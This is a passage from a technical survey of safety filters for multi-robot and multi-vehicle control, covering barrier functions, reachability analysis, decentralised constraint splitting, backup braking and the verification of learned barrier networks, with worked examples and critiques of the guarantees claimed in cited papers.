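- at every state with h ≥ 0, at least one action within the agents' limits satisfies the barrier condition.

The second requirement is the harder one to check because it covers every state in the set, including states that never occurred in testing.

The braking function from the introduction, h = d − (v₁² + v₂²)/4, is valid for the corridor robots. If both robots brake at 2 m/s², the gap and their combined stopping distance shrink at the same rate, v₁ + v₂. So dh/dt = 0, which satisfies the condition for any α.

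Wang and colleagues also build their barrier from braking, but they use the relative speed of the two robots. With maximum accelerations b₁ and b₂, their function for two robots on a line is

h = √(2(b₁ + b₂)d) − (v₁ + v₂),

where d is now the gap in excess of a required safety distance. The square root is the highest closing speed that the pair can still reduce to zero in time, and h is the amount by which the actual closing speed stays below it. This lets one robot reverse out of the other's way. If robot 1 approaches at 2 m/s and robot 2 is stationary, robot 2 can back away while robot 1 brakes, and half a metre is enough. In a corridor where robots can't reverse, robot 1 needs a full metre, so the same function is invalid there.

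The table compares the smallest gap that each function permits, assuming maximum braking of 2 m/s², speeds of at most 2 m/s and no extra safety distance.

| Barrier function | Smallest gap, both at 2 m/s | Smallest gap, one at 2 m/s and one stationary | Valid in the corridor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gap | 0 m | 0 m | No |
| High-order, α₁ = 2 | 2 m | 1 m | No |
| High-order, α₁ = 1 | 4 m | 2 m | Yes |
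| Individual braking distances | 2 m | 1 m | Yes |
| Relative speed, as in Wang and colleagues | 2 m | 0.5 m | No, only if robots can reverse |

The high-order barrier with α₁ = 2 permits the same smallest gaps in these two cases as the valid braking function, but only one of them has a proof. The two conditions differ in what they require at the edge of the set, so the set alone doesn't show whether a filter's guarantee holds.

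Xu and colleagues write that no general method yields a valid barrier function when actions are limited, and that engineers therefore often use candidate functions that aren't guaranteed to be valid. One method works in principle for systems with few state variables, but it takes a lot of computation.

### Computing the largest invariant set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the question of how well the agents could do if avoiding a collision were their only aim. For a pair of agents in state s, the value function V(s) is the smallest distance that will ever occur between them if both act as well as possible from now on:

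V(s) = the maximum, over all their possible actions, of the minimum future distance.

The agents can stay safe forever if V(s) is at least the required distance r; otherwise, they cannot prevent a violation. The states with V(s) ≥ r therefore form the largest invariant set, and any valid barrier function for the same safety rule protects all or part of this set.

In the corridor, the robots do best by braking fully, and the gap between them is smallest once they have stopped. V, measured as this gap, is therefore d − (v₁² + v₂²)/4, the valid braking function from earlier.

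Most systems have no such formula, so a program computes V numerically on a grid of states. One simple version first sets V at each grid point to the current distance. It then repeatedly replaces V with the smaller of the current distance and the best value the agents could reach a short time later, until the values settle. This resembles computing a shield's winning region, except that it stores a distance for each state instead of deleting states. In continuous time, the same reasoning gives a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

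*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to simulated air taxis. These fly at 30 to 90 m/s, can't stop in the air, and turn slowly, at no more than 0.1 radians per second. Each taxi has four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. A pair needs only five, because only the relative position, the relative heading and the two speeds matter. Computing V took less than an hour on one graphics processor. This is done before the flight, so it doesn't slow the filter down in use.

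A third taxi would add four variables. With 50 grid values per variable, five variables give 50⁵ grid points, about 312 million, and nine give 6.25 million times as many. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method works for a pair of taxis but not for a fleet.

### Using the value function as a barrier

The value function can also serve as a filter on its own. The simplest design lets the policy act until V falls to r, then applies the best evasive action. Choi, Lee and colleagues (*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, 2021) warn that filters based on reachability can be overly cautious or switch rapidly between extreme commands. Quadratic programs with a barrier condition intervene more gently, but they need a valid barrier function. The paper combines the two approaches by using reachability analysis to compute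 a control barrier-value function, which then serves as the quadratic program's barrier.

For the air taxis, Choi and colleagues use B = V − r, where V is the smallest future distance if both taxis take their best actions. While they do, V can't fall, because the minimum covers fewer future moments as time passes. So in any safe state where V is differentiable, some allowed joint action gives dB/dt ≥ 0, which is stronger than the barrier condition requires.

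They claim only that the condition holds "almost everywhere", because V can have kinks and, for some kinds of motion, jumps. They call their computation exact, in contrast to methods that learn V with a neural network. That contrast is fair, but computing V on a grid still introduces some numerical error, which the idealised proof does not account for.

### From one pair to a team

A filter for a team of n agents needs one barrier constraint per pair, or n(n − 1)/2 constraints in total. That is 190 for twenty agents and 4,950 for a hundred. In the simplest design, a central computer puts all the constraints into one quadratic program and solves for the joint action. Wang and colleagues prove that the team stays safe if every pair's h starts non-negative and the joint action always satisfies every constraint. The theorem assumes that such an action exists. Having a valid barrier for each pair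 doesn't guarantee this, because avoiding one neighbour can mean moving towards another.

Most pairs of robots in a large team are too far apart to need a constraint. Wang and colleagues calculate a radius beyond which two robots satisfy their constraint whatever they do, so the program can leave those pairs out. The number of constraints per robot then depends on how many others fit inside that radius. Even so, their central program took 11.8 milliseconds per step for 20 robots and 238.3 milliseconds for 100.

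A barrier-function filter also protects the real robots of the Robotarium, described in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016). Remote users run their own controllers on these robots, and the filter changes the controllers' commands as little as the safety constraints allow.

### Splitting each constraint between two robots

To do without the central computer, Wang and colleagues divide each pair's constraint into two parts. On a line, the constraint has the form

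a₁ + a₂ ≤ c,

where a₁ and a₂ are the robots' accelerations towards each other, and c depends on their gap, speeds and acceleration limits. The two parts are

a₁ ≤ c·b₁/(b₁ + b₂) and a₂ ≤ c·b₂/(b₁ + b₂).

The two robots' separate constraints add up to the original constraint, so each robot can solve its own small optimization program without knowing what the other proposes to do. For 100 robots, this took about 8 milliseconds per step.

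The shares matter because a robot can only brake as hard as its hardware allows. Suppose one robot can brake at 6 m/s² and the other at 2 m/s², and c is −6 m/s², so their braking must total 6 m/s². The proportional split requires 4.5 and 1.5 m/s², which both can manage. An even split would require 3 m/s² from each, which is more than the weaker robot can manage. The safety proof holds for any shares that add up to one. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) uses an adjustable responsibility share for each robot in a pair.

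The proof requires the team to start in the protected set and both robots to always keep to their parts. The robots must also calculate the same c, so they need matching barrier functions and must know each other's acceleration limits. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) addresses teams in which robots don't know their neighbours' limits and must estimate them from local measurements.

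If one robot violates its share of the constraint, the other's compliance may not prevent a collision. In the earlier example of velocity-controlled robots, with α = 2 per second, an initial gap of 1.5 m and an even split, each robot may approach at d metres per second when the gap is d metres. Suppose robot 2 ignores this limit and keeps driving at 2 m/s, while robot 1 drives as fast as its limit permits. The gap closes at d + 2 metres per second and reaches zero after about 0.56 seconds. Robot 1 obeys its constraint throughout and has almost stopped when robot 2 hits it.

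Splitting also makes the filter more cautious. At the same gap of 1.5 m, the central program would allow speeds of 2 and 0.5 m/s, because their sum is below 3. With the split, robot 1 must slow to 1.5 m/s even though robot 2 isn't using its full share. Independent masks cause the same kind of loss in shields. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, 20 robots starting on a circle all crossed to the opposite side without colliding under both versions, but they moved much more slowly near each other with the split.

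Wang and colleagues recover some of the lost freedom by letting each robot relax the condition temporarily. They multiply γh³ by a factor of at least one, which the quadratic program chooses along with the action. The proof still works because h can fall faster but can't cross zero. In a simulation with two robots, this reduced the filter's intervention time from 4.5 to 2.9 seconds.

Choi and colleagues have both aircraft solve the same joint program instead of splitting the constraint, and each aircraft carries out its own part of the solution. This keeps the flexibility of the central filter for that pair, but each aircraft needs the other's proposed action. If the other aircraft might not cooperate, a second version of the filter assumes its worst possible action and uses a value function computed for that case.

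The split relies on continuous time, where dh/dt is a sum of one term for each robot. Xu and colleagues point out that the two robots' motions interact over a finite control step, so the pair may violate its constraint even if each robot satisfies its half.

Wang and colleagues also tested the split filter on real wheeled robots whose controllers they had designed to cause collisions. All the robots reached their goals without colliding. The proof doesn't cover these runs, because it treats each robot as a point that can accelerate in any direction, which a wheeled robot can't do.

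## When limited braking and conflicting constraints break the proof

A barrier-function filter must find an action that satisfies all its constraints at every step. If no such action exists, the quadratic program has no solution and the safety proof no longer applies, even if the filter's model of the robots is exact. This can happen when the barrier condition does not require braking early enough, or when the constraints from a robot's neighbours together rule out every action.

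### Braking too late

For a filter that works in time steps, the usual barrier condition is

h(next step) ≥ (1 − λ)·h(now),

where λ is the largest fraction of h that the agents may use up in one step. Xu and colleagues explain why this one-step condition can fail. It permits the same fractional loss at any speed, but a car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed.

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a stopped car. It can brake at 6 m/s², the filter acts every 0.1 s, h is the gap, and λ is 0.5. The car covers 1 m per step, so the filter lets it hold its speed as long as the gap is at least 2 m. One step after the gap reaches 2 m, it is 1 m, and the car may cover only 0.5 m in the next step. It would have to slow from 10 to 5 m/s in 0.1 s, but its brakes can reduce its speed by only 0.6 m/s in that time. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 8.3 m, so the car should have started to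 brake more than 6 m before the gap reached 2 m.

A smaller λ makes the filter intervene sooner, but the program can still have no solution. With λ = 0.1, the car may hold its speed until the gap is 9 m. The condition then requires it to slow to 9 m/s within one step, which is again more than its brakes can do. Full braking from there would still stop the car in time, but the program rules it out because it violates the barrier condition.

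### A robot between two others

Three robots stand on a line. They can reverse, and each can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in either direction. The middle robot is at rest, and the outer two approach it at 1.5 m/s from a distance of 0.75 m on each side. The filter uses the high-order barrier from the previous section with α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 4, which limits each pair's combined acceleration towards each other to

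8 × 0.75 − 6 × 1.5 = −3 m/s².

Each pair must therefore brake by a total of 3 m/s². The outer robot can provide at most 2 m/s², so the middle robot must accelerate away from it by at least 1 m/s². If a is the middle robot's acceleration to the right, the left neighbour's constraint requires a ≥ +1 and the right neighbour's requires a ≤ −1. No acceleration satisfies both, although either pair alone would have a solution.

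The robots could still avoid a collision. If the outer two brake fully, each stops after 0.56 m, leaving 0.19 m between it and the middle robot. The program is unsolvable only because the barrier condition is stricter than safety requires.

With a less cautious barrier, the robots can get into a worse position. Suppose the gaps are 0.5 m and the filter uses the relative-speed barrier of Wang and colleagues. Its value is positive for both pairs because each pair could avoid a collision on its own. If an outer robot brakes while the middle one retreats, the gap between them shrinks by only 0.28 m. But the middle robot can't retreat from both neighbours at once. The outer robots need 1.12 m in total to stop and the two gaps total only 1 m, so a collision is unavoidable despite the positive barrier values.

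### Slack variables

The controller has to output an action even when the program has no solution. A common remedy is to add slack variables, which allow the program to violate a constraint at a high cost. For the middle robot, with a proposed acceleration a_proposed and a large penalty p, the program becomes:

minimise (a − a_proposed)² + p·(s₁² + s₂²)

subject to a ≥ 1 − s₁, a ≤ −1 + s₂, and s₁, s₂ ≥ 0.

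The program with slack always has a solution. If the policy proposes a = 0, the program returns a = 0 with s₁ = s₂ = 1, so the robot stays where it is and violates both original constraints by 1 m/s². This is harmless with gaps of 0.75 m if the outer robots brake fully, but with gaps of 0.5 m the filter would still return an action and the robots would collide.

The barrier proof requires every slack to be zero at every step, so the guarantee ends at the first positive slack, which engineers can log. Positive slack is common in dense traffic. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, filters with a one-step condition needed slack in 18% to 59% of steps.

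### A guarantee that assumes a solution

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni et al., NeurIPS 2025) claims to guarantee safety in both training and deployment. A high-level policy chooses a skill for each vehicle, such as cruising at constant speed, and a quadratic program with barrier constraints carries it out. Only the constraints that steer the vehicle towards the skill's goal have slack, so the program can't relax the safety constraints to make progress.

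This makes the barrier constraints strict, but it can also make the program unsolvable, because each vehicle has limited acceleration and steering and each neighbour adds another constraint. Under the paper's theorem, the vehicles are safe if their actions satisfy the barrier constraints. The theorem doesn't establish that such actions always exist, so the claimed guarantee assumes a solvable program.

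The test results are still good. In five simulated road layouts, 93% to 99% of vehicles reached their destinations, compared with 11% to 85% for the best competing method, depending on the layout. When Ahmad and colleagues randomly dropped road-boundary constraints half of the time, success at the roundabout fell from 99% to 60%, which shows that the barrier constraints contributed to these results.

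The remaining failures don't show how often the program was unsolvable, because some may come from errors in the filter's approximate vehicle model. The simulator also left each crashed vehicle on the road for two seconds as a fixed obstacle. This obstacle could suddenly appear within the braking distance of a car close behind, which breaks the paper's assumption that every constraint holds when it first appears.

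### Leaky corners

The middle robot with half-metre gaps was in what reachability researchers call a leaky corner, a state in which each pair could avoid a collision on its own but the group can't. Choi and colleagues show an example with simulated air taxis. Two taxis on course for a near-collision avoided each other with the pairwise filter. When a third joined, all three pairs started in their pairwise safe sets and all three taxis tried to keep clear, but they still came closer than the required distance.

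Finding all leaky corners would require a reachability computation for the whole group, which is already impractical for three taxis. Conventional aviation largely avoids the problem. According to Choi and colleagues, existing collision-avoidance systems rely on the assumption that no conflict involves more than two aircraft, and earlier planning usually ensures this. Their method, Layered Safe MARL, trains the agents to do that planning themselves.

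The method uses two value functions. The first is V from the previous section, which assumes that both agents do their best to avoid each other. The second, V_worst, is the smallest future distance between the agents if one tries to keep them apart and the other tries to bring them together. V_worst determines a conflict range, beyond which a single neighbour cannot force a violation. This range is 1 m for small drones that must stay 0.5 m apart, and about 1.4 km for air taxis that must stay 670 m apart.

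The method has three layers:

1. **Training to avoid crowds.** A penalty applies when an agent has more than one neighbour within its conflict range and they are getting closer. A single close neighbour costs nothing. The first half of training runs without a filter. After that, the filter is active and the required distance grows gradually from zero, so that the agents don't become overcautious early on.
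2. **Choosing the most urgent pair.** Each agent computes the barrier value B = V − r for every neighbour it observes, where r is the required distance, and selects the neighbour with the lowest value.
3. **Filtering that pair.** The agent solves the pairwise program for itself and the selected neighbour, ignoring all others.

The third layer has only one barrier constraint, so constraints can't conflict within the program, but avoiding one aircraft can still conflict with avoiding another. The pairwise proof also requires both agents to carry out their parts of the same solution. If taxi A selects B but B selects C, A relies on a manoeuvre that B may never make.

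### What Layered Safe MARL proves and what it achieves

Choi and colleagues prove that there are actions that keep all of an agent's neighbours at a safe distance from it forever if V is at least the required distance for every neighbour and V_worst is below that distance for at most one. The agent and its one close neighbour cooperate to avoid each other, and the other neighbours are far enough away to keep clear whatever the agent does.

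The result doesn't cover collisions between neighbours, whose evasive manoeuvres may conflict. There is also no proof that the trained policy stays within the states the result covers, since the penalty only encourages this. Choi and colleagues state that their formal guarantee covers only pairs of agents.

In simulations with eight drones, the paper's method had no near-collisions in 25 episodes. With two other methods, drones were too close together in 9.1% of the trajectory data (learned barrier) and 8.8% (hand-designed barrier). The paper describes its result as guaranteeing complete safety with more agents, which is too strong a claim for 25 episodes and a pairwise proof.

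Air taxis are harder to keep apart because they can't stop in flight. The table shows results for eight taxis merging into one air corridor and sixteen taxis in two crossing corridors, again from 25 episodes each. "Too close" is the share of the trajectory data in which taxis were closer than the required 1,500 feet (about 460 m).

| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: too close |
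|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and crowding penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

The full method was the fastest in both scenarios. It cut violations by more than half in the merging scenario, but in the crossing scenario it was hardly safer than training with neither filter nor penalty. No violation rate was zero, as expected when the guarantee doesn't extend beyond pairs.

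In the hardware test, three palm-sized Crazyflie drones had to pass through two shared waypoints and then land at separate places. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the full method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second run took longer because the filter kept one drone away from the others at its first waypoint, and it had to come round again. Choi and colleagues report one completion time per policy, so the test shows that training with the filter can save time on real drones but gives little evidence of how often they would collide.

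### Keeping a way to stop

A backup manoeuvre handles both late braking and conflicting constraints. If the whole team can brake to a standstill without a collision, that joint action is safe for every pair of agents. A filter that always preserves this option can't run out of safe actions.

Model predictive shielding checks the option by simulation. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, apply it to learning teams. They call a state recoverable if every agent can brake as hard as possible from it and come to rest without a collision. At each step, their algorithm proceeds as follows:

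1. Simulate one step with every agent's learned action, followed by full braking.
2. If all agents come to rest safely, execute the learned actions.
3. Otherwise, switch the agents that would not stop safely to braking and simulate again. Repeat this until the check succeeds.
4. If the check still fails and there are no further agents to switch, make all agents brake.

The repetition is necessary because one agent's braking can endanger another. In the paper's example, the middle of three agents is heading for an obstacle, so the algorithm makes it brake. The agent on its right would then hit it, so that agent has to brake too. The agent on the left can keep moving, whereas a simpler version of the algorithm would have stopped all three.

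The safety proof is by induction. If the present state is recoverable, braking by all agents leads to another recoverable state, because the agents can continue the same braking manoeuvre from there. Braking, the last option, therefore always passes the check. The algorithm executes any other option only after checking that it also leads to a recoverable state, so a team that starts in a recoverable state always remains in one. This property is called recursive feasibility. The check needs only a short simulation at each step, because agents at rest stay safe.

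For the three robots on a line, the state with gaps of 0.75 m is recoverable, so this filter would make the outer robots brake where the barrier program had no solution. It would never have let them reach gaps of 0.5 m at that speed.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known and free of randomness, that the state includes every obstacle, and that the agents start at rest. They tested three or four agents with three or four obstacles, over 500 simulated episodes. With four agents and four obstacles, the unfiltered policy kept agents safe less than half the time. The selective shield and the shield that stops every agent both prevented all violations, but in many cases agents reached their goals ten times as often with the selective one. The selective shield came close to the unfiltered policy in reaching goals with three agents but fell well behind with four, probably because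 the agents had to brake for each other more often.

### A barrier that looks ahead to standstill

Model predictive shielding either accepts an action or replaces it with full braking. The filter of Xu and colleagues uses the same kind of backup but makes smaller corrections. For each safety constraint, it predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked fully while steering along its lane. The backup value B is the smallest margin in this prediction, from the next step until all vehicles have stopped. At 50 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s², the prediction takes 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds. The filter requires that

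B(next step) ≥ (1 − λ)·B(now)

and chooses the closest action to the proposed one that satisfies this.

Full braking always satisfies the condition when B is non-negative. The prediction stays the same except that it loses its first moment, so its smallest margin can't decrease. This holds for all constraints at once, so they never conflict.

For the car approaching a stopped one at 10 m/s, B is roughly the gap minus the stopping distance of 8.3 m. With λ = 0.5, the car may hold its speed until the gap is about 10.3 m, compared with 2 m under the one-step condition. From then on, there is always enough room to brake.

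The paper assumes that the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts (A1), that they start in a safe state from which they can still avoid collisions and later arrivals preserve this (A2), and that they all cooperate and share their data without delay (A3). The theorems require slightly more than A2, because braking along the lane must be enough to avoid a collision. The proof therefore doesn't cover a start from which only swerving would prevent one.

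### Why half a constraint each is not enough

Splitting a pair's constraint between two vehicles can fail over a finite time step. An earlier backup filter allots each vehicle half of the permitted reduction in distance. Each vehicle then checks its own deviation, assuming that the other follows its backup prediction.

As an exaggerated example, suppose two point vehicles have backup predictions 5 m apart, one west of the other. Each then deviates from its prediction by 1 m towards the other and 3 m north. Each is still √(4² + 3²) = 5 m from the other's predicted position, so neither detects a loss of distance. But both have moved north by the same amount, so the actual distance between them is only 3 m.

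This error shrinks with the product of the two deviations, so it becomes negligible over a very short time, but it doesn't vanish over a tenth of a second. Xu and colleagues avoid it by having both vehicles measure their deviations along the same fixed direction that separates their backup predictions. In the example, each vehicle then records a loss of 1 m, which gives the correct total of 2 m. The vehicles may divide the permitted loss in any proportion, and the filter gives the larger share to the vehicle approaching the other.

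The filter also uses slack without losing its guarantee. It computes a candidate action with an approximate quadratic program that allows slack, then accepts the action only if it passes an exact check without slack. If the action fails, the filter tries up to three corrections. If those also fail, it applies full braking, which always passes the check when the system is in the certified set.

### Comparing the filters

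The table gives the full results of the test from the introduction, in which Xu and colleagues ran each of eleven filters 60 times. They deliberately used policies from early in training, which drove fast and collided often. Sixteen vehicles drove on a roundabout and twelve at an intersection, and half the runs used a map that the policy hadn't seen in training. In the table, a fallback means the filter switched a vehicle to full braking, and throughput is the number of vehicles reaching their exits per second.

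| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle steps | Throughput | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 | – |
| One-step, simplified lane geometry | 1.22 | 60 | – | 0.75 | 4.7 ms |
| One-step, exact geometry | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 | 8.0 ms |
| One-step, vehicles as discs | 0.47 | 60 | – | 1.04 | 7.1 ms |
| One-step, smoothed distance | 0.38 | 60 | – | 0.91 | 11.3 ms |
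| One-step, optimised distance | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 | 15.8 ms |
| Backup, fixed horizon, half split | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 | 15.5 ms |
| Backup to standstill, half split | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 1.21 | 14.2 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12.3 ms |
| Backup to standstill, centralised | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 | 80.6 ms |
| Backup to standstill, rounded vehicle shapes | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 1.20 | 9.0 ms |
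| New filter | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 12.6 ms |

Every collision with a one-step filter came after its optimization program became unsolvable, which more accurate vehicle shapes do not prevent. Looking far enough ahead made the difference, since vehicles still collided when the one-step filter used exact shapes, but not when a filter used rounded shapes and predicted their motion to standstill.

Model predictive shielding was as safe as the new filter and had almost the same throughput, but it switched vehicles to full braking about twenty times as often. The new filter's main advantage over shielding is therefore that it intervenes more gently. Its advantage over the centralised version is speed. In a separate timing test, the centralised version took longer than the 100 ms control period with 20 or more vehicles.

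Both filters that left the certified set without colliding use a half split. One differs from the new filter only in how it splits the constraints, so the four runs in which it left the set show that the error in the half split also occurs in ordinary simulated traffic. At the worst moment, the predicted clearance fell short by 1.21 m. Because the required clearances are only 10 cm between vehicles and 2 cm from lane boundaries, full braking at that moment would have led to a collision or taken a vehicle over a lane boundary.

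No collision followed, but the proof no longer ruled one out. Vehicles outside the certified set may avoid a collision by steering or because another vehicle happens to move away, but a different policy might have led to a crash in the same situation. With the new filter, the theorem rules out such a crash as long as its assumptions hold, whereas 60 runs without a collision could only put an upper limit on the collision rate.

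The count of runs outside the certified set depends on the backup manoeuvre. Xu and colleagues measured every filter against their own margins and braking manoeuvre. This is fair to the two half-split filters, which use the same margins and manoeuvre, but a filter that relies on swerving could leave this set and still have its own valid proof.

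## Learned barrier functions and their verification

A valid barrier function is hard to find by hand. The braking formula for the corridor robots takes a few lines of algebra, and a grid computation works for a pair of air taxis, but neither works for a swarm of drones with complicated dynamics and any number of neighbours. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to act as the barrier function. Training produces a function for almost any system but doesn't prove that the function is valid, which is usually harder.

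### Training the network

In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train two networks together. One is the agent's policy and the other is its barrier function h. Both take in the agent's own state and the states of nearby agents. The training algorithm collects states from simulated runs and adds up three kinds of penalty:

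- max(0, γ − h) at each sampled starting state, where h should be positive;
- max(0, γ + h) at each sampled dangerous state, where h should be negative;
- max(0, γ − dh/dt − αh) at each sampled state with h ≥ 0, where the barrier condition should hold.

Each penalty is zero if its requirement holds by at least the margin γ, which is 0.01 in the implementation, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. The algorithm adjusts both networks to reduce the total penalty, called the loss. It can reduce the third penalty by changing either h or the policy, because the policy determines how h changes over time.

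The trained policy then chooses the actions itself, and h serves as a certificate, a function whose properties would prove the policy safe. Qin and colleagues also adjust the actions during testing to meet the barrier condition as far as possible. This adjustment works like a safety filter but is not guaranteed to succeed.

### Why zero loss is not a proof

The barrier proof requires the condition to hold at every state with h ≥ 0, but the loss covers only the sampled states. Suppose the network for the two corridor robots has learned just the gap between them, h = d. The training data consists of states where the robots are 1 to 3 m apart and neither drives faster than 0.9 m/s, plus a few overlapping positions, with negative d, as dangerous examples.

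With α = 2 per second, dh/dt + αh equals 2d − (v₁ + v₂), which is at least 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at every sample with h ≥ 0. All three penalties are zero, but the plain gap is not a valid barrier function for these robots because it stays positive even when they are driving too fast to stop in time.

Faster robots in the training data would expose this error, but the states between samples would still be unchecked. If dh/dt + αh can change by at most 10 per unit of distance in the state space, a sample where it equals 0.01 proves the condition only within 0.001 units of that sample, or one millimetre if the variables are positions in metres. For a trained network, the bound of 10 would itself have to come from a separate analysis.

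Statistical learning theory offers a weaker conclusion. If the training trajectories are independent draws from some distribution, it can bound how often the condition fails on new trajectories from the same distribution. Qin and colleagues give such a bound but point out that it doesn't cover the trajectories that the trained policy itself produces. They alternate between running the latest policy and retraining on the results, and argue that the difference between the training trajectories and the policy's own becomes negligible once this process settles, though they leave a systematic treatment to future work. Even if they are right, the bound only limits how often failures occur and doesn't rule them out.

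### From one agent to a team of any size

Qin and colleagues prove that if every agent starts with its own h ≥ 0 and always satisfies its barrier condition, no agents ever collide. Each agent evaluates h from local information, but dh/dt also depends on how its neighbours move. The condition therefore has to hold for the policies the neighbours actually use, and an agent with a different controller can make it fail for every agent nearby.

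An agent's set of neighbours also changes over time. The barrier proof assumes that h changes continuously, so it would fail if a new neighbour came into range and h jumped from, say, 0.3 to −0.1. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) criticises the 2021 method for ignoring such changes and for being unable to distinguish cooperating agents from obstacles. An agent that treats everything as an obstacle is overcautious, and one that mistakes an obstacle for a cooperating agent can crash.

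Graph barrier functions address both problems. The network receives a graph whose nodes are the agents and the obstacles they sense, with edges between those within range, and it can process any number of neighbours. In *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025) explain how a valid function avoids jumps. Each agent receives information from a wide radius, but only neighbours within a smaller radius may affect h, so a new neighbour enters the graph before it can affect h.

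The theorem in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), the conference version of GCBF+, covers a team of a given size. In GCBF+, Zhang, So and colleagues prove the stronger result that a single graph barrier function can certify a team of any size. They assume that the sensing radius is large enough for some allowed action to keep the agents safe once an obstacle comes into view, so their proof assumes that part of the feasibility problem from the previous section is already solved.

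All of these theorems assume a valid barrier function. Training produces only a candidate, which is what Zhang, So and colleagues call theirs. It has been proved that one function can protect a thousand agents, but only test results support the claim that the trained network is such a function.

### What the tests measured

Qin and colleagues trained with eight agents and tested with up to 1,024, reporting low but nonzero collision rates. Zhang, So and colleagues also trained with eight agents and tested with more than 1,000. Their environments with obstacles had eight obstacles in training and up to 128 in testing.

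The earlier version of GCBF+ switched between a controller that headed for the goal and a network that avoided collisions, which sometimes left agents deadlocked. It also did not account for the limits of the motors. GCBF+ uses one policy for both purposes and looks ahead from sampled states to estimate which belong to the invariant set. Bousias and colleagues, who train in a similar way, describe how to combine the two aims. At each sampled state, a central quadratic program finds the action closest to that of a nominal, goal-seeking controller that still satisfies the learned barrier condition. The policy then learns to imitate that action using only local information.

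GCBF+ raised the success rate from close to 20% with the earlier version to over 95% in crowded two-dimensional environments with obstacles, and from under 10% to over 55% in complex environments with nonlinear dynamics. Success also requires reaching the goal, so some of the remaining failures may not be collisions. Still, a failure rate of up to 45% is much higher than a casual reader might expect from the any-size theorem.

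The hardware trials used Crazyflie drones, the same palm-sized type used to test Layered Safe MARL. The drones, eight of them in one task, swapped places in a crowded space with static and moving obstacles and docked on a moving target. Zhang, So and colleagues report no collisions. These flights are good evidence that the learned policy can run on real machines, but they can't show that the barrier condition holds at states the drones never visited.

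Bousias and colleagues build symmetries into the network. Rotating a whole scene by 90 degrees should rotate the safe actions with it, so the network has to learn only one version of each situation. In their simulations, this improved safety and task success over earlier methods, including in larger and denser swarms. Where the dynamics have the same symmetry, a check at one state also covers its rotated copies, which reduces the set of states to examine but still leaves it infinite.

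DGPPO (2025) learns a graph barrier function without known equations of motion or a nominal policy. This makes it usable on more systems, but a proof is harder to obtain because the verification methods below need either the equations of motion or a trustworthy bound on the error of an approximate model. Without either, one can test the barrier condition only on observed transitions.

### Checking the condition at every state

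Verification starts once training has finished. With B for the trained network, the statement to prove is:

- for every x in the safe set, either B(x) < 0 or max over allowed u of ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αB(x) ≥ 0;
- for every x outside the safe set, B(x) < 0.

One approach uses satisfiability solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. The engineer gives the solver the negation of the statement above. Any state that satisfies the negation is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the barrier function is valid. This is slow because the solver must handle the exact nonlinear formula of the whole network.

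Mixed-integer programming suits networks made of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A binary variable records whether each unit is on or off, and once these variables are fixed, the network is linear. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. According to Vertovec and colleagues, both approaches scale poorly with the size of the network.

Linear bound propagation replaces an exact formula with simpler linear upper and lower bounds. Linear bounds are useful because terms in the same variable can cancel. Suppose that, for x between 0 and 1, the left side of the barrier condition is x² − x + 0.3. Its minimum is 0.05, which is positive, so the condition holds. Bounding each term separately gives x² ≥ 0 and −x ≥ −1, for a total lower bound of −0.7, which is too low to prove the condition. Halving the interval repeatedly helps, but near the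 middle the pieces must shrink to 1/32 before the bound becomes positive. The tangent to x² at 0.5 gives x² ≥ x − 0.25, so the two x terms cancel and the lower bound is 0.05 without splitting the interval.

Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). For each simplex, they compute linear bounds layer by layer for the network's value and gradient, bound the equations of motion in the same way, and combine the results. The combined bounds either prove the barrier condition, reveal a violation, or are inconclusive. If they are inconclusive, the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again. If every simplex passes, the proof covers all the states in the simplices, including those between the corners.

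The table shows their six test cases. The solver used for comparison, dReal, could not be applied to the last two.

| Units in each hidden layer | Linear bounds: time | Regions examined | Satisfiability solver: time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 144.7 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | – |
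| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | – |

On the problems both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. The largest verified network had 512 hidden units and took under two and a half minutes on an old consumer graphics card. The slowest case had only 128 hidden units but took 36 minutes and required three million regions. It was probably the cart-pole, which has four state variables, the maximum for any system in the paper. Most of the systems had two.

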